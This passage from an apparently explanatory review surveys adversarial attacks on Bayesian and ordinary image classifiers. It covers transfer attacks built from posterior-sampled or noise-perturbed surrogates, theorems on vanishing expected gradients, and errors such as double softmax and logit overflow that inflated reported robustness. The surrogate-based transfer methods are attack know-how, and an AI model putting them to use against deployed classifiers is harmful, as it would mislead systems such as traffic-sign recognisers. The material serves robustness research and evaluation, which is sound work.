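Weight noise looks like a strong defence in the first row but useless in the second. The noise moves the decision boundary only slightly, so an attacker can overcome it with a change about 50% larger. The drop was even sharper on MNIST, from 66.3% at a confidence of 0 to 0.0% at a confidence of 5.

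Separately trained networks differ much more from each other than noisy copies of one network do, so the pool resisted the attack better. But this attacker used a single surrogate. When Zhou and colleagues jointly attacked ten networks from a pool of 100 and had another random ten vote on the result, the defence worked at an attack confidence of zero but became much less effective from about 10.

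The paper also reports 58.0% accuracy on MNIST at a confidence of 5 when up to 50 noisy copies vote. That figure is hard to believe, because single noisy copies were right 0.0% of the time under the same attack, and copies that are all wrong can't produce a correct vote. The two tests probably differed in a way the paper doesn't describe.

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, used trained BNNs instead of added noise. They computed every attack on an ordinary convolutional network and then tried the same images on BNNs with a similar architecture. The table shows accuracies for a limit of 0.10 per pixel, with the BNN trained by Bayes by Backprop:

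| Attack on the ordinary network | Traffic signs (43 classes): ordinary | Traffic signs: BNN | Satellite images (2 classes): ordinary | Satellite images: BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.8% | 60.0% | 45.4% | 58.5% |
| PGD | 2.4% | 78.8% | 1.8% | 28.4% |
| PGD with momentum | 2.3% | 62.9% | 1.8% | 26.3% |

On traffic signs, the BNN did far better than the network that Pang and colleagues had attacked. They conclude that Bayesian networks are remarkably robust, but they didn't test the attack on a second ordinary network. A separately trained ordinary network would also have resisted to some extent, as the networks in Zhou and colleagues' pool did, so these figures don't show how much the random weights contributed. On the satellite images, the attack transferred well. The BNN was right only 28.4% of the time under PGD, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

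Pang and colleagues call some of their attacks "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the ordinary network. None of these attacks used the BNN's gradients, and the paper leaves attacks designed for BNNs to future work.

### Why failed transfer says little about robustness

A transferred attack can fail because it changes the input in a direction that doesn't affect the target network. Suppose an ordinary network has a margin of $0.05-\delta_1$ and a random network has an average margin of $0.05-\delta_2$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes to the first and second pixels, each limited to 0.1 in size. The best attack on the ordinary network raises the first pixel, which has no effect on the random network. An attack using the random network's own gradient would raise the second pixel and lower the average margin to $-0.05$. The two networks are equally easy to fool, but an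 adversarial example made for either one doesn't work on the other.

A model's accuracy under a transferred attack is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the best attack, and the limit can be far above the true value. For example, iterated attacks transferred poorly to a defense that randomly resizes and pads images, but expectation over transformation (EOT) broke it completely.

### Sampling surrogates from a posterior

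An attacker who wants to fool an ordinary network can use Bayesian methods to get many surrogates from one training run. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture, training data and regularisation settings but not its weights, and can't query it. The weights depend on the random starting point and on the random order of the training examples, so from the attacker's point of view they are a random variable. Gubri and colleagues argue that this variable approximately follows the Bayesian posterior. The best attack is then the one that minimises the true class's average probability over the posterior:

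$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[p(y\mid x+\delta,\theta)\big].$$

This is the same problem as attacking a BNN, except that the BNN exists only on the attacker's computer. The argument depends on ordinary training behaving like a draw from the posterior. Other researchers have observed this in experiments, but Gubri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved it.

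The attacker draws the surrogates with cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), which divides training into cycles. Each cycle starts with large steps that move the weights to a new peak of the posterior. It ends with small steps and added noise, during which the attacker saves a few sets of weights. On ImageNet, five cycles of 45 epochs (passes over the training data) gave 15 networks.

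The attack itself is PGD without a random start. Each of its 50 steps uses the gradient of just one saved network, and the attack goes through the networks in a shuffled order. It therefore takes no more computation than an attack on a single network. (With one network per step, it follows the average loss and not the loss of the average probability in the formula above.)

The alternative is a deep ensemble, a set of networks that the attacker trains separately from scratch. The table gives success rates against an unseen network of the same architecture (ResNet-50 for ImageNet and PreResNet-110 for CIFAR-10). The $\ell_\infty$ limit was 4/255 on both datasets.

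| Surrogates | ImageNet: epochs | ImageNet: $\ell_\infty$ | ImageNet: $\ell_2$ | CIFAR-10: epochs | CIFAR-10: $\ell_\infty$ | CIFAR-10: $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary network | 130 | 57.8% | 65.0% | 300 | 77.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 ordinary networks | 260 | 74.3% | 80.4% | 600 | 84.8% | 52.1% |
| 5 ordinary networks | 650 | 92.8% | 94.5% | 1,500 | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| 15 ordinary networks | 1,950 | 98.3% | 98.5% | 4,500 | 97.8% | 62.1% |
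| cSGLD samples | 225 | 90.8% | 94.4% | 300 | 92.7% | 92.4% |

On ImageNet, attacks computed on the cSGLD samples transferred as well as attacks computed on between four and five separately trained networks, which would have taken 2.5 to 2.8 times as much computation to train. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, an attacker with enough computation would still do better with 15 separately trained networks.

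The large $\ell_2$ advantage on CIFAR-10 has another cause, which is that about 59% of the ordinary networks' gradients were almost zero, compared with 3% for the cSGLD samples. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can still use the sign of a tiny gradient, which is probably why the ordinary surrogates did much better under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The attacker could probably have closed much of the $\ell_2$ gap by attacking the logits.

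An experiment on MNIST is awkward for the theory. HMC comes closest to sampling the true posterior, so its draws should make the best surrogates. Gubri and colleagues used it on a network with one hidden layer of 512 units and attacked an ordinary network of the same design:

| Surrogate | Gradients that were practically zero | Success, $\ell_\infty$ | Success, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cSGLD | 4.6% | 61.8% | 99.2% |
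| 1 ordinary network | 77.6% | 58.8% | 44.2% |
| Variational inference | 60.6% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| HMC | 85.6% | 1.2% | 2.7% |

Variational inference had fewer vanishing gradients than the ordinary network and still did far worse, so vanishing gradients can't be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that Gubri and colleagues took the settings for HMC and variational inference from a different study, so these methods may have approximated a posterior that didn't match how the targets were trained. Either way, using a Bayesian method doesn't guarantee a good surrogate.

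### Adding noise to one trained network

*Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs much less training. The attacker starts with one trained network with weights $\hat w$, treats the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\hat w,\sigma^2 I)$ as the posterior over its weights, and draws new weights from it at every step of the attack. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of noise as a defence, but here it keeps the attack from relying on details of one network.

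If the attacker has the training data, ten epochs of fine-tuning help further. The aim is for all the noisy copies to classify well, so the attacker minimises the loss at the worst likely shift of the weights. To a first approximation, that shift follows the gradient $\nabla L$ of the training loss with respect to the weights:

$$\Delta w^{*} = \lambda\,\frac{\nabla L(\hat w)}{\|\nabla L(\hat w)\|},$$

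where $\lambda$ sets its size. Each update combines the gradient at $\hat w$ with the gradient at a slightly shifted set of weights, so it takes about twice as much computation as a normal one. A last refinement, SWAG, records the weights during fine-tuning and uses their mean and variance to give the Gaussian a better shape.

Li and colleagues attacked six other architectures on CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18, with a limit of 4/255, and ten on ImageNet from a ResNet-50, with a limit of 8/255. The table shows how much each part of the method contributed:

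| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, average of six targets | ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | ImageNet, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 43.1% | 35.6% | 15.6% |
| With weight noise | 57.4% | 63.5% | 31.0% |
| With noise and fine-tuning | 79.0% | 90.0% | 51.0% |
| With noise, fine-tuning and SWAG | 83.4% | 98.1% | 73.2% |

Over all ten ImageNet targets, the average success rate rose from 27.7% with the ordinary network to 91.3% with the full method. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning added more than the noise did. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better-trained surrogate rather than from sampling, but the averages don't show how much would remain if an attacker fine-tuned the network and then attacked it without noise.

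Li and colleagues also report higher success rates than Gubri and colleagues at a limit of 4/255, for example 77.9% against 65.1% on a ResNeXt-50 and 61.2% against 31.1% on an EfficientNet-B0. The comparison uses cSGLD surrogates that Gubri and colleagues trained for 135 epochs. Their 225-epoch surrogates were stronger, with a success rate of 90.8% on a ResNet-50 compared with 78.7% for the 135-epoch ones, so the real gap is probably smaller.

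### A bound on transfer

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, derive an upper limit on how often a transferred attack fails. They treat the attack as something that the attacker learns from a sample of $K$ surrogate models, just as a network learns from a sample of images, and use PAC-Bayesian theory, which limits the gap between results on a sample and results on the distribution behind it. Let $\hat x$ be the attacked image, $R_T$ its average failure over the distribution of possible targets, and $\hat R_S$ its average failure over the $K$ surrogates, both measured by a loss between 0 and 1. With a probability of at least $1-\eta$ over the choice of surrogates,

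$$R_T(\hat x)\ \le\ \hat R_S(\hat x)\;+\;\Big[\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(\hat x+e)-\hat R_S(\hat x)\Big]\;+\;\frac{1}{c_1}D(P_T\,\|\,P_S)\;+\;c_2 r\;+\;\epsilon_K .$$

- The first term is how often the attack fails on the surrogates themselves.
- The bracket measures sharpness, meaning how much worse the attack can get if the image moves by up to $\rho$. An attack in a flat region has a low value.
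- $D$ is the discrepancy between the target distribution $P_T$ and the surrogate distribution $P_S$. It only takes into account inputs that already work well on the surrogates, those with an average failure of at most $r$.
- The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ trade the discrepancy off against $r$.
- The sampling error $\epsilon_K$ shrinks as the number of surrogates grows.

In the bound, more surrogates reduce $\epsilon_K$ but leave $D$ unchanged, which fits the finding that more gradients from the wrong family couldn't raise the slope above 0.40. Zheng and colleagues classify Bayesian surrogates as a method that reduces the discrepancy but neglects sharpness. Their own attack is designed to reduce both, using surrogates from four groups (convolutional and transformer-like networks, each with ordinary and with adversarial training) and searching for a perturbation that still works when the image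 changes slightly.

However, the bound has little practical value as a guarantee. An attacker who doesn't know the target distribution can't calculate $D$. In the simplest version, $D$ is the largest difference between average failure on the targets and on the surrogates, taken over all inputs that work on the surrogates. The theorem then establishes little more than that the gap for one such input can't exceed the largest gap.

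The sampling error can also be too large to be useful. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 15 surrogates, 95% confidence and a radius $\rho$ equal to the perturbation limit, $\epsilon_K$ is about 6, although a failure rate can't exceed 1. Bringing $\epsilon_K$ below 1 would take more than 500 surrogates. A larger radius lowers $\epsilon_K$ but increases the sharpness term.

The bound also applies only to the average over possible targets, so a particular target may resist an attack with a low bound. A high bound doesn't show that targets are safe, because the attack may still succeed.

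### Between two Bayesian models

An attacker may also face a Bayesian target without knowing its posterior. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) designs attacks for an attacker who knows the model, prior and posterior, then extends them to an attacker with partial knowledge. The attacker with partial knowledge can fit a second Bayesian model and attack that. Drawing more samples from the second model makes the attack more precise, but against the wrong posterior, so whether it works on the target depends on which information the attacker lacks.

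How well an attack transfers is easy to calculate for the simplest model that Arce and colleagues use, a Bayesian linear regression with two input features, true coefficients of $-1$ and $2$, and about 700 training examples. The attacker wants to raise the average prediction and can change the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can raise the prediction by about $0.5\sqrt{5}\approx 1.12$. An attacker with only a third of the training data estimates the coefficients slightly less accurately, but the direction of the attack is typically off by less than two degrees, which reduces the effect by less than 0.1%.

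An attacker loses far more from not knowing about a feature than from having less data. One who knows about and changes only the second feature raises the prediction by 1.0, and one who knows about and changes only the first raises it by 0.5. These numbers come from a linear model with two coefficients and plenty of data. A neural network has many more weights to estimate, so its attacker would probably lose more from having less data.

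### What favours and what hinders transfer

An attack is more likely to work on another model if it pushes the input well past the surrogate's decision boundary. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, raising the attack's confidence setting from 0 to 20 lowered the accuracy of the other networks in the pool from 80.7% to 57.5%. This also made the change to the input about 3.5 times as large, so an attacker with a strict limit on its size may not be able to do this.

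**A suitable architecture.** Gubri and colleagues trained cSGLD surrogates of one architecture at a time for 135 epochs and attacked five ImageNet networks with a limit of 4/255:

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-50 | DenseNet-121 | MNASNet | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 65.2% | 61.5% | 51.8% | 31.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 54.1% | 50.7% | 65.8% | 53.4% | 32.5% |
| MNASNet | 6.8% | 4.7% | 8.3% | 25.3% | 12.2% |
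| EfficientNet-B0 | 17.8% | 13.9% | 19.7% | 63.7% | 46.9% |

Attacks usually worked best on the surrogate's own architecture, but success rates between architectures were far from symmetric. Attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled MNASNet 51.8% of the time, while attacks in the other direction succeeded only 6.8% of the time. The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain this difference. The target's margin and the size of its gradient also matter, and an iterated attack can drift towards features that only the surrogate uses.

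When the target's architecture was unknown, Gubri and colleagues combined surrogates of the four other architectures. Against EfficientNet-B0, attacks using one ordinary network of each architecture succeeded 49.7% of the time, while attacks using cSGLD samples of each succeeded 79.4% of the time for the same number of training epochs. Randomly resizing and padding the image at each step also helped, raising the success rate of the ResNet-50 samples against DenseNet-121 from 61.5% to 81.2%.

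In theory, an attack transfers more easily when the networks that a defender might use differ little from one another. Zhou and colleagues found that using a pool of networks protected traffic-sign classifiers less well than classifiers for the other two datasets, and they estimated that the traffic-sign classifiers' weights varied less from one training run to the next. This fits the theory, but with only three datasets, other differences between them could explain the result.

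An attack can transfer much less well to a target trained in a different way. Li and colleagues' full method had an average success rate of 91.3% against ordinary convolutional networks, but only 11.0% against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where a plain attack reached 9.3%. Against four vision transformers, it succeeded between 21.7% and 43.5% of the time. Against a ResNet-50 protected by randomised smoothing, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, it succeeded 29.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the plain attack. Smoothing normally involves training the network on noisy images, so this result doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the random noise at prediction time.

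## Are Bayesian networks robust without special training?

An adversarially trained network resists attacks because it was trained on them. Several researchers have argued that a BNN doesn't need this training because averaging over the posterior cancels the gradients that an attacker would follow. A theorem supports the idea for infinitely wide networks. But when Feng and colleagues tested BNNs of practical size on standard image datasets, ordinary PGD attacks succeeded, and much of the earlier evidence for robustness turned out to come from errors in the attack code.

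### Gal and Smith's two conditions

Gal and Smith (2018) proved in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no adversarial examples if it both gives the same answer under every transformation that leaves the data distribution unchanged and is unsure about any input far from the training data.

The proof relies on continuity. Near a training point or a transformed copy of one, the model's output can't differ much from the correct label. Everywhere else its predictions are uncertain, so the model can't give a confident wrong answer for any input.

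Their example has two classes, each a sphere in many dimensions, one inside the other. Other researchers had trained an ordinary network on 50 million points from two such spheres and still found points on the spheres that it misclassified. A model whose output doesn't change when its input is rotated needs only one training point per sphere, because every other point on the sphere is a rotated copy of it.

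Gal and Smith count a changed image as adversarial only if the model is confident both before and after the change, for example with a probability above 0.9. If an attack on a two-class network lowers the true class's probability from 0.95 to 0.40, the label changes and robust accuracy falls, but the image isn't adversarial by their definition. Their proof therefore supports using the network to reject uncertain inputs more than using it to classify them correctly.

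The first condition is also very hard to verify, because nobody can list every transformation that leaves the distribution of photographs unchanged, let alone build them all into a network.

### How the expected gradient can vanish

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, looked instead at the gradient that an attacker averages over the posterior. They assumed an extremely wide network, unlimited training data, an uninformative prior and draws from the exact posterior. They also assumed that the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. (Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so real images fill only a thin part of that space.)

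Where a smooth loss is exactly zero, it is at its minimum, so its gradient with respect to the network's output is zero for any network, Bayesian or not.

1. With unlimited data, every network drawn from the posterior fits the data perfectly. All draws therefore agree on the surface, and moving along it changes the label only where the true label changes.
2. Any other slope must point away from the surface. The data don't determine the output there, so different draws can have quite different slopes.
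3. For every set of weights with an outward slope $v$, another set fits the data equally well and has the slope $-v$.
4. If the posterior gives both sets equal weight, their slopes cancel in the average.

Suppose the second of two pixels is black ($x_2=0$) in every training image. Half the draws have the score $x_1+3x_2$ and the other half have $x_1-3x_2$. A positive score is correct. At $(0.2,\ 0)$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, an attacker can fool a draw of the first kind by lowering $x_2$ and a draw of the second kind by raising it. The average score is $x_1$, so changing the second pixel doesn't affect it.

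The 2020 argument had a gap at the fourth step, because a partner with the opposite slope doesn't necessarily have equal weight. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) closed the gap for a special case in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. In the journal version (2025), they describe the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture that they now prove.

Their proof uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A kernel $K(x,x')$ specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. As a BNN with independent Gaussian priors gets wider, it approaches a Gaussian process. After training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the average output is

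$$\bar f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

where the coefficients $a_i$ depend on the training data but not on $x$. Suppose the data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, and let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to it, so that $v\cdot x_i=0$ for every training input. If the kernel depends only on the product of its inputs, $K(x,x')=g(x\cdot x')$, the slope in that direction is

$$v\cdot\nabla\bar f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)=0 .$$

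The kernel of a wide network also depends on $x\cdot x$, which adds a term proportional to $v\cdot x$. That term is also zero if $x$ is in the subspace. This version of the theorem holds for any amount of training data, but it covers only the average slope. The variance of the slope generally isn't zero, so individual draws can still have steep slopes.

### What a zero gradient leaves open

The theorem concerns the slope at a data point, but an attacker may move some distance away. Moving a point $m$ in the subspace by $u$ along a perpendicular unit vector $v$ gives $x=m+uv$. Then $x\cdot x=\|m\|^2+u^2$, so the average output of a wide network can depend on $u^2$. Such a function is flat at $u=0$ and usually sloped everywhere else.

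This does no harm with the common kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2}$, because the move multiplies the average output by $e^{-u^2/2\ell^2}$, which shrinks it but can't change its sign. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for other kernels. If both kinds of draw in the two-pixel example also contain the term $-30x_2^2$, the average score at $x_1=0.2$ is $0.2-30x_2^2$. Its slope at $x_2=0$ is zero, but at $x_2=0.1$ the score is $-0.1$ and the label is wrong. An attack that starts exactly at the image doesn't move the second pixel, but one that starts at $x_2=0.01$, where the slope is $-0.6$, goes straight to the adversarial example.

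Assuming that the data lie in a flat subspace is also a strong assumption. Thousands of varied handwritten digits span nearly every direction in pixel space, except those of the border pixels that are black in every image. The exact result therefore covers few directions that an attacker on MNIST would want to use. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on curved surfaces, but they don't prove it. Their reasoning is plausible, because with many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, and a small patch of a curved surface is almost flat.

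The draws must also come from the true posterior. Variational inference usually fits only one peak of the posterior, so its draws tend to resemble each other. If most of them have slopes close to $v$ and few have slopes near $-v$, the average slope stays close to $v$. Other kinds of randomness may not help either. Carbone and colleagues expect no protection from bootstrapping, which trains each network on a resampled dataset, because the resulting networks differ along the surface but not away from it.

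Bortolussi and colleagues measured how much slope remains in networks of finite width. Their inputs were points on a diagonal line in the plane, so the surface was known exactly. The table gives the average slope perpendicular to the line, for networks with one hidden layer. (Label noise is the standard deviation of the error that the model assumes in its training targets.)

| Network | 16 hidden units | 64 hidden units | 512 hidden units |
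|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, label noise 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| HMC, label noise 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Ordinary network | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.123 |

The BNNs had much smaller slopes than the ordinary network, as the theorem predicts. But the ordinary network's slope also fell by more than two thirds as it got wider, so width explains part of the effect. A small slope also doesn't fully protect a network, because FGSM uses only the gradient's signs and can still work if they are right, a limitation noted in both papers.

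### The first experiments

Carbone and colleagues attacked BNNs with 250 draws per gradient, on 500 images from each dataset, with a limit of 0.1. For comparison, they also added or subtracted 0.1 at random for every pixel. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Network | Random changes | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
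| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

They took the high accuracies under FGSM and PGD as support for the theorem. But random changes did more damage than either gradient attack in three of the four rows, so the attacks were missing harmful changes within the limit. PGD was also weaker than FGSM in three rows, although it had 15 steps to find a more harmful change. Both results are typical of gradient masking.

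They also found that the average gradient shrank with more draws, but averaging does this to any noisy gradient. In the earlier example with a mean gradient of length 1 and a total variance of 10, the length falls from about 3.3 with one draw to 1.05 with a hundred, even though the mean isn't zero. The measured gradients settled around zero, which is better evidence, but rounding errors in a very confident network can produce the same result.

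Bortolussi and colleagues later ran new tests on networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, using 50 draws per gradient. The limit was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST.

| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 33.4% | 89.1% | 41.0% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 50.8% | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 63.9% |

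PGD was now at least as strong as FGSM on every network, and the variational network's figure on MNIST was 43 points lower than in 2020. The HMC network still looked far more robust than the ordinary one. But it also made more than five times as many mistakes on clean MNIST digits, so it may simply have learned a smoother function. Feng and colleagues cite Blaas and Roberts (2021), who found that a narrow prior made variational networks more robust but kept them from fitting the data.

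In a larger comparison of more than 1,000 networks, Bortolussi and colleagues found that more accurate HMC networks were more robust to FGSM, while more accurate ordinary networks tended to be less robust. They used a different attack strength for each training method, so the results show trends within each method but not which method is more robust.

### Attacks without gradients

If the gradients are uninformative, an attacker can search without them. Yuan and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which treats possible changes to the image as a population:

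1. Draw a number of random changes within the limit.
2. Add each change to the image and compute the loss of the BNN's averaged prediction.
3. Pick random pairs of candidates and keep the one with the higher loss from each pair.
4. Combine the winners into new candidates and alter some of them at random.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of generations and return the best candidate.

On MNIST networks trained with HMC, this method found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images that gradient attacks had left correctly classified. On FashionMNIST, it improved on PGD by up to 30%. The tests used the same limits as the second set by Bortolussi and colleagues, so at least some of the apparent robustness of HMC networks came from weak attacks. However, the PGD attack had only five steps, and Yuan and colleagues note that the HMC networks still had considerably higher robust accuracy than published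 results for ordinary networks.

Cruder approximations of the posterior gave less protection. Under PGD, robust accuracy on MNIST was about 95% for HMC but only about 10% for SWAG's Gaussian approximation. On FashionMNIST, PGD was the strongest attack except against HMC networks. This pattern fits the theory's prediction that gradients cancel only near the true posterior, but a numerical fault that affected the HMC networks most could also explain it.

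Bortolussi and colleagues report gradient-free results that favour BNNs. They used ZOO, which estimates the slope for each pixel $i$ from two queries:

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+h e_i)-\mathcal{L}(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only that pixel and $h$ is a small step. ZOO was much less effective on BNNs than on ordinary networks, and HMC networks resisted it best. But ZOO estimates the same slope that backpropagation computes. If the loss is flat around the image, both methods return zero. The genetic algorithm compares points all over the permitted region, so it can find a weakness beyond the flat part. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, ZOO did no better than PGD against HMC networks on MNIST, while the genetic algorithm did much better.

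### The 2024 re-examination

Feng and colleagues went through the published code behind several claims of BNN robustness, corrected the errors they found and ran the attacks again. For the MNIST networks of Carbone and colleagues, the results changed completely:

| Network | Clean | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
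| Variational inference | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The errors don't account for the whole drop. The original paper gives a limit of 0.1 per pixel, while Feng and colleagues describe the corrected attack with a limit of 0.3 and used 40 PGD steps instead of 15. At 0.1, even the ordinary network in the later tests by Bortolussi and colleagues kept 33.4%. Measuring the effect of the errors alone fairly would require running both versions of the attack at the same limit.

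Comparing BNNs with ordinary networks under the same attack is more useful. Feng and colleagues trained new networks with four inference methods and attacked the loss of the averaged prediction, using 40 steps and the limits given earlier for each dataset. The table shows robust accuracy for small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
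|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57% | 6.73% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.64% | 5.50% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.60% | 5.45% | 43.85% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary network | 1.10% | 8.02% | 23.95% | 4.74% |

The BNNs had no meaningful advantage under PGD, and the ordinary network did slightly better on the two easier datasets. A one-step test isn't enough, because on CIFAR-10 function-space inference led the ordinary network by almost 20 points under FGSM but by less than half a point under PGD.

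Feng and colleagues repeated the tests at a range of smaller limits, because a limit at which every network fails could hide a difference between networks. At these smaller limits, robust accuracy depended heavily on training settings such as the prior variance and the number of epochs, and they found no marked advantage for BNNs. They also cite Arno Blaas's 2021 doctoral thesis, which compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness.

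None of this refutes the theorem. Feng and colleagues accept the theoretical analysis and dispute only that it explains anything about practical networks. Their HMC network had about 100,000 parameters, so it is still unknown how a much larger one would behave. They describe an HMC run on 10,000 MNIST images that kept 100 samples after discarding the first 100, and such a short run may not represent the true posterior well. A defender of the theory could say that no experiment has come close to its conditions, but then the theory would also offer no protection to the networks people can train today.

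The journal version of the theorem paper repeats the claim that BNNs resist both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. It could hardly have replied to this critique, because the journal accepted the paper on 30 March 2024 and the critique appeared as a preprint in April.

### What went wrong in the evaluations

Softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies softmax itself, but BNN code usually returns averaged probabilities, so the software applies softmax a second time. Feng and colleagues found this mistake in all the earlier work they examined. In a ten-class problem, a prediction of 100% for one class becomes $e/(e+9)$, or about 23%, and the loss can only vary between 1.46 and 2.46, which they say weakens the attack.

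The size of this effect is unclear because several errors were corrected at once. In a two-class problem, a second softmax on the averaged prediction rescales the gradient without changing any signs, so FGSM and PGD would take the same steps as they would without it, unless the gradient rounds to zero. The error is easily fixed by computing the loss as the negative logarithm of the averaged probability.

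Numerical overflow probably did more harm. Carbone and colleagues' networks produced such large logits that the gradient was exactly zero for many images. PGD doesn't change a pixel whose gradient is zero, so the attack returned those images almost unchanged and the evaluation counted them as robust.

Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the result on the original network. In a two-class network, this reduces a logit lead of 50 to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 62% and gives a usable gradient. Dividing by 100 also makes softmax nearly linear, so the attack is close to one on averaged logits, which Sitawarin and colleagues found to be stronger against random transformations. They recommend checking throughout the attack that the gradients never vanish.

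The same evaluation averaged the gradients of individual draws instead of using the gradient of the averaged prediction. This made the overflow problem worse, because every saturated draw contributed a zero gradient to the average.

The evaluation of the regularised BNN by Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021) had different problems. Their attack computed each gradient on one random draw, although the network predicted with an average over draws. The PGD step size was at least 10,000, although the permitted change was at most 0.3. With steps that large, the projection sends every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its range each time, so the attack can never settle at a point in between. Feng and colleagues averaged the prediction over 20 draws and set the step to a tenth of the limit. With a limit of 0.16, these changes lowered accuracy from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM and from 11.4%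 to 4.2% under PGD.

Another mistake involved a dropout network trained to tell cats from dogs. Its batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, were still in training mode and used the statistics of each test batch. The result for one image therefore depended on the others in its batch, and a batch made up entirely of attacked images could be detected from its statistics. Evaluators should use fixed statistics in the normalisation layers at test time but leave dropout on, since dropout is part of the model.

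Some checks can expose a faulty attack without anyone reading the code. Random noise should never do more damage than a gradient attack with the same limit on pixel changes, and extra steps shouldn't make an attack weaker. Accuracy should collapse when the limit is large enough. At 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier that still scores well was not tested with a working attack. If PGD fails, Feng and colleagues suggest trying AutoAttack and designing an attack specific to the prediction system.

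### Training Bayesian networks against attacks

Ordinary Bayesian training doesn't protect a network, so several groups have added attacks to the training. Adv-BNN was an early example. Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) observed, according to Feng and colleagues, that training a BNN directly on adversarial examples can make the posterior collapse onto a single solution, which removes the variety a BNN is supposed to have. Their paper, *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk for a Robust Adversarial Defense*, adds a term to the training objective to prevent this.

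In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues trained on the worst case that a mathematical bound allows, instead of on the examples that an attack happens to find. For a linear score $w\cdot x$ and a limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel, the lowest possible score is

$$w\cdot x-\varepsilon\,(|w_1|+\dots+|w_n|).$$

With weights $(0.8,\ -0.5)$ and input $(0.6,\ 0.2)$, the score is 0.38, and changing each input coordinate by at most $\varepsilon=0.1$ can't lower it below 0.25. Bounds for deep networks are looser because each layer adds some slack.

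A valid bound holds against every attack, so a badly written attack can't inflate it. But certified guarantees cover much smaller changes than the usual test limits, and papers often also report accuracy under attack. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in this paper's attack code too. The paper reported 40% robust accuracy for an HMC network on FashionMNIST at a limit of 0.1, but they estimate the correct figure is around 6%.

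They also object that these methods are no longer standard Bayesian inference. Variational inference fits its approximation $q(w)$ by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

This works because the data in the first term are the same data that define the posterior. If training replaces them with adversarial examples or adds other terms, the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. This matters little to someone who only wants correct labels, but someone who uses the network's uncertainty loses the usual justification for trusting it.

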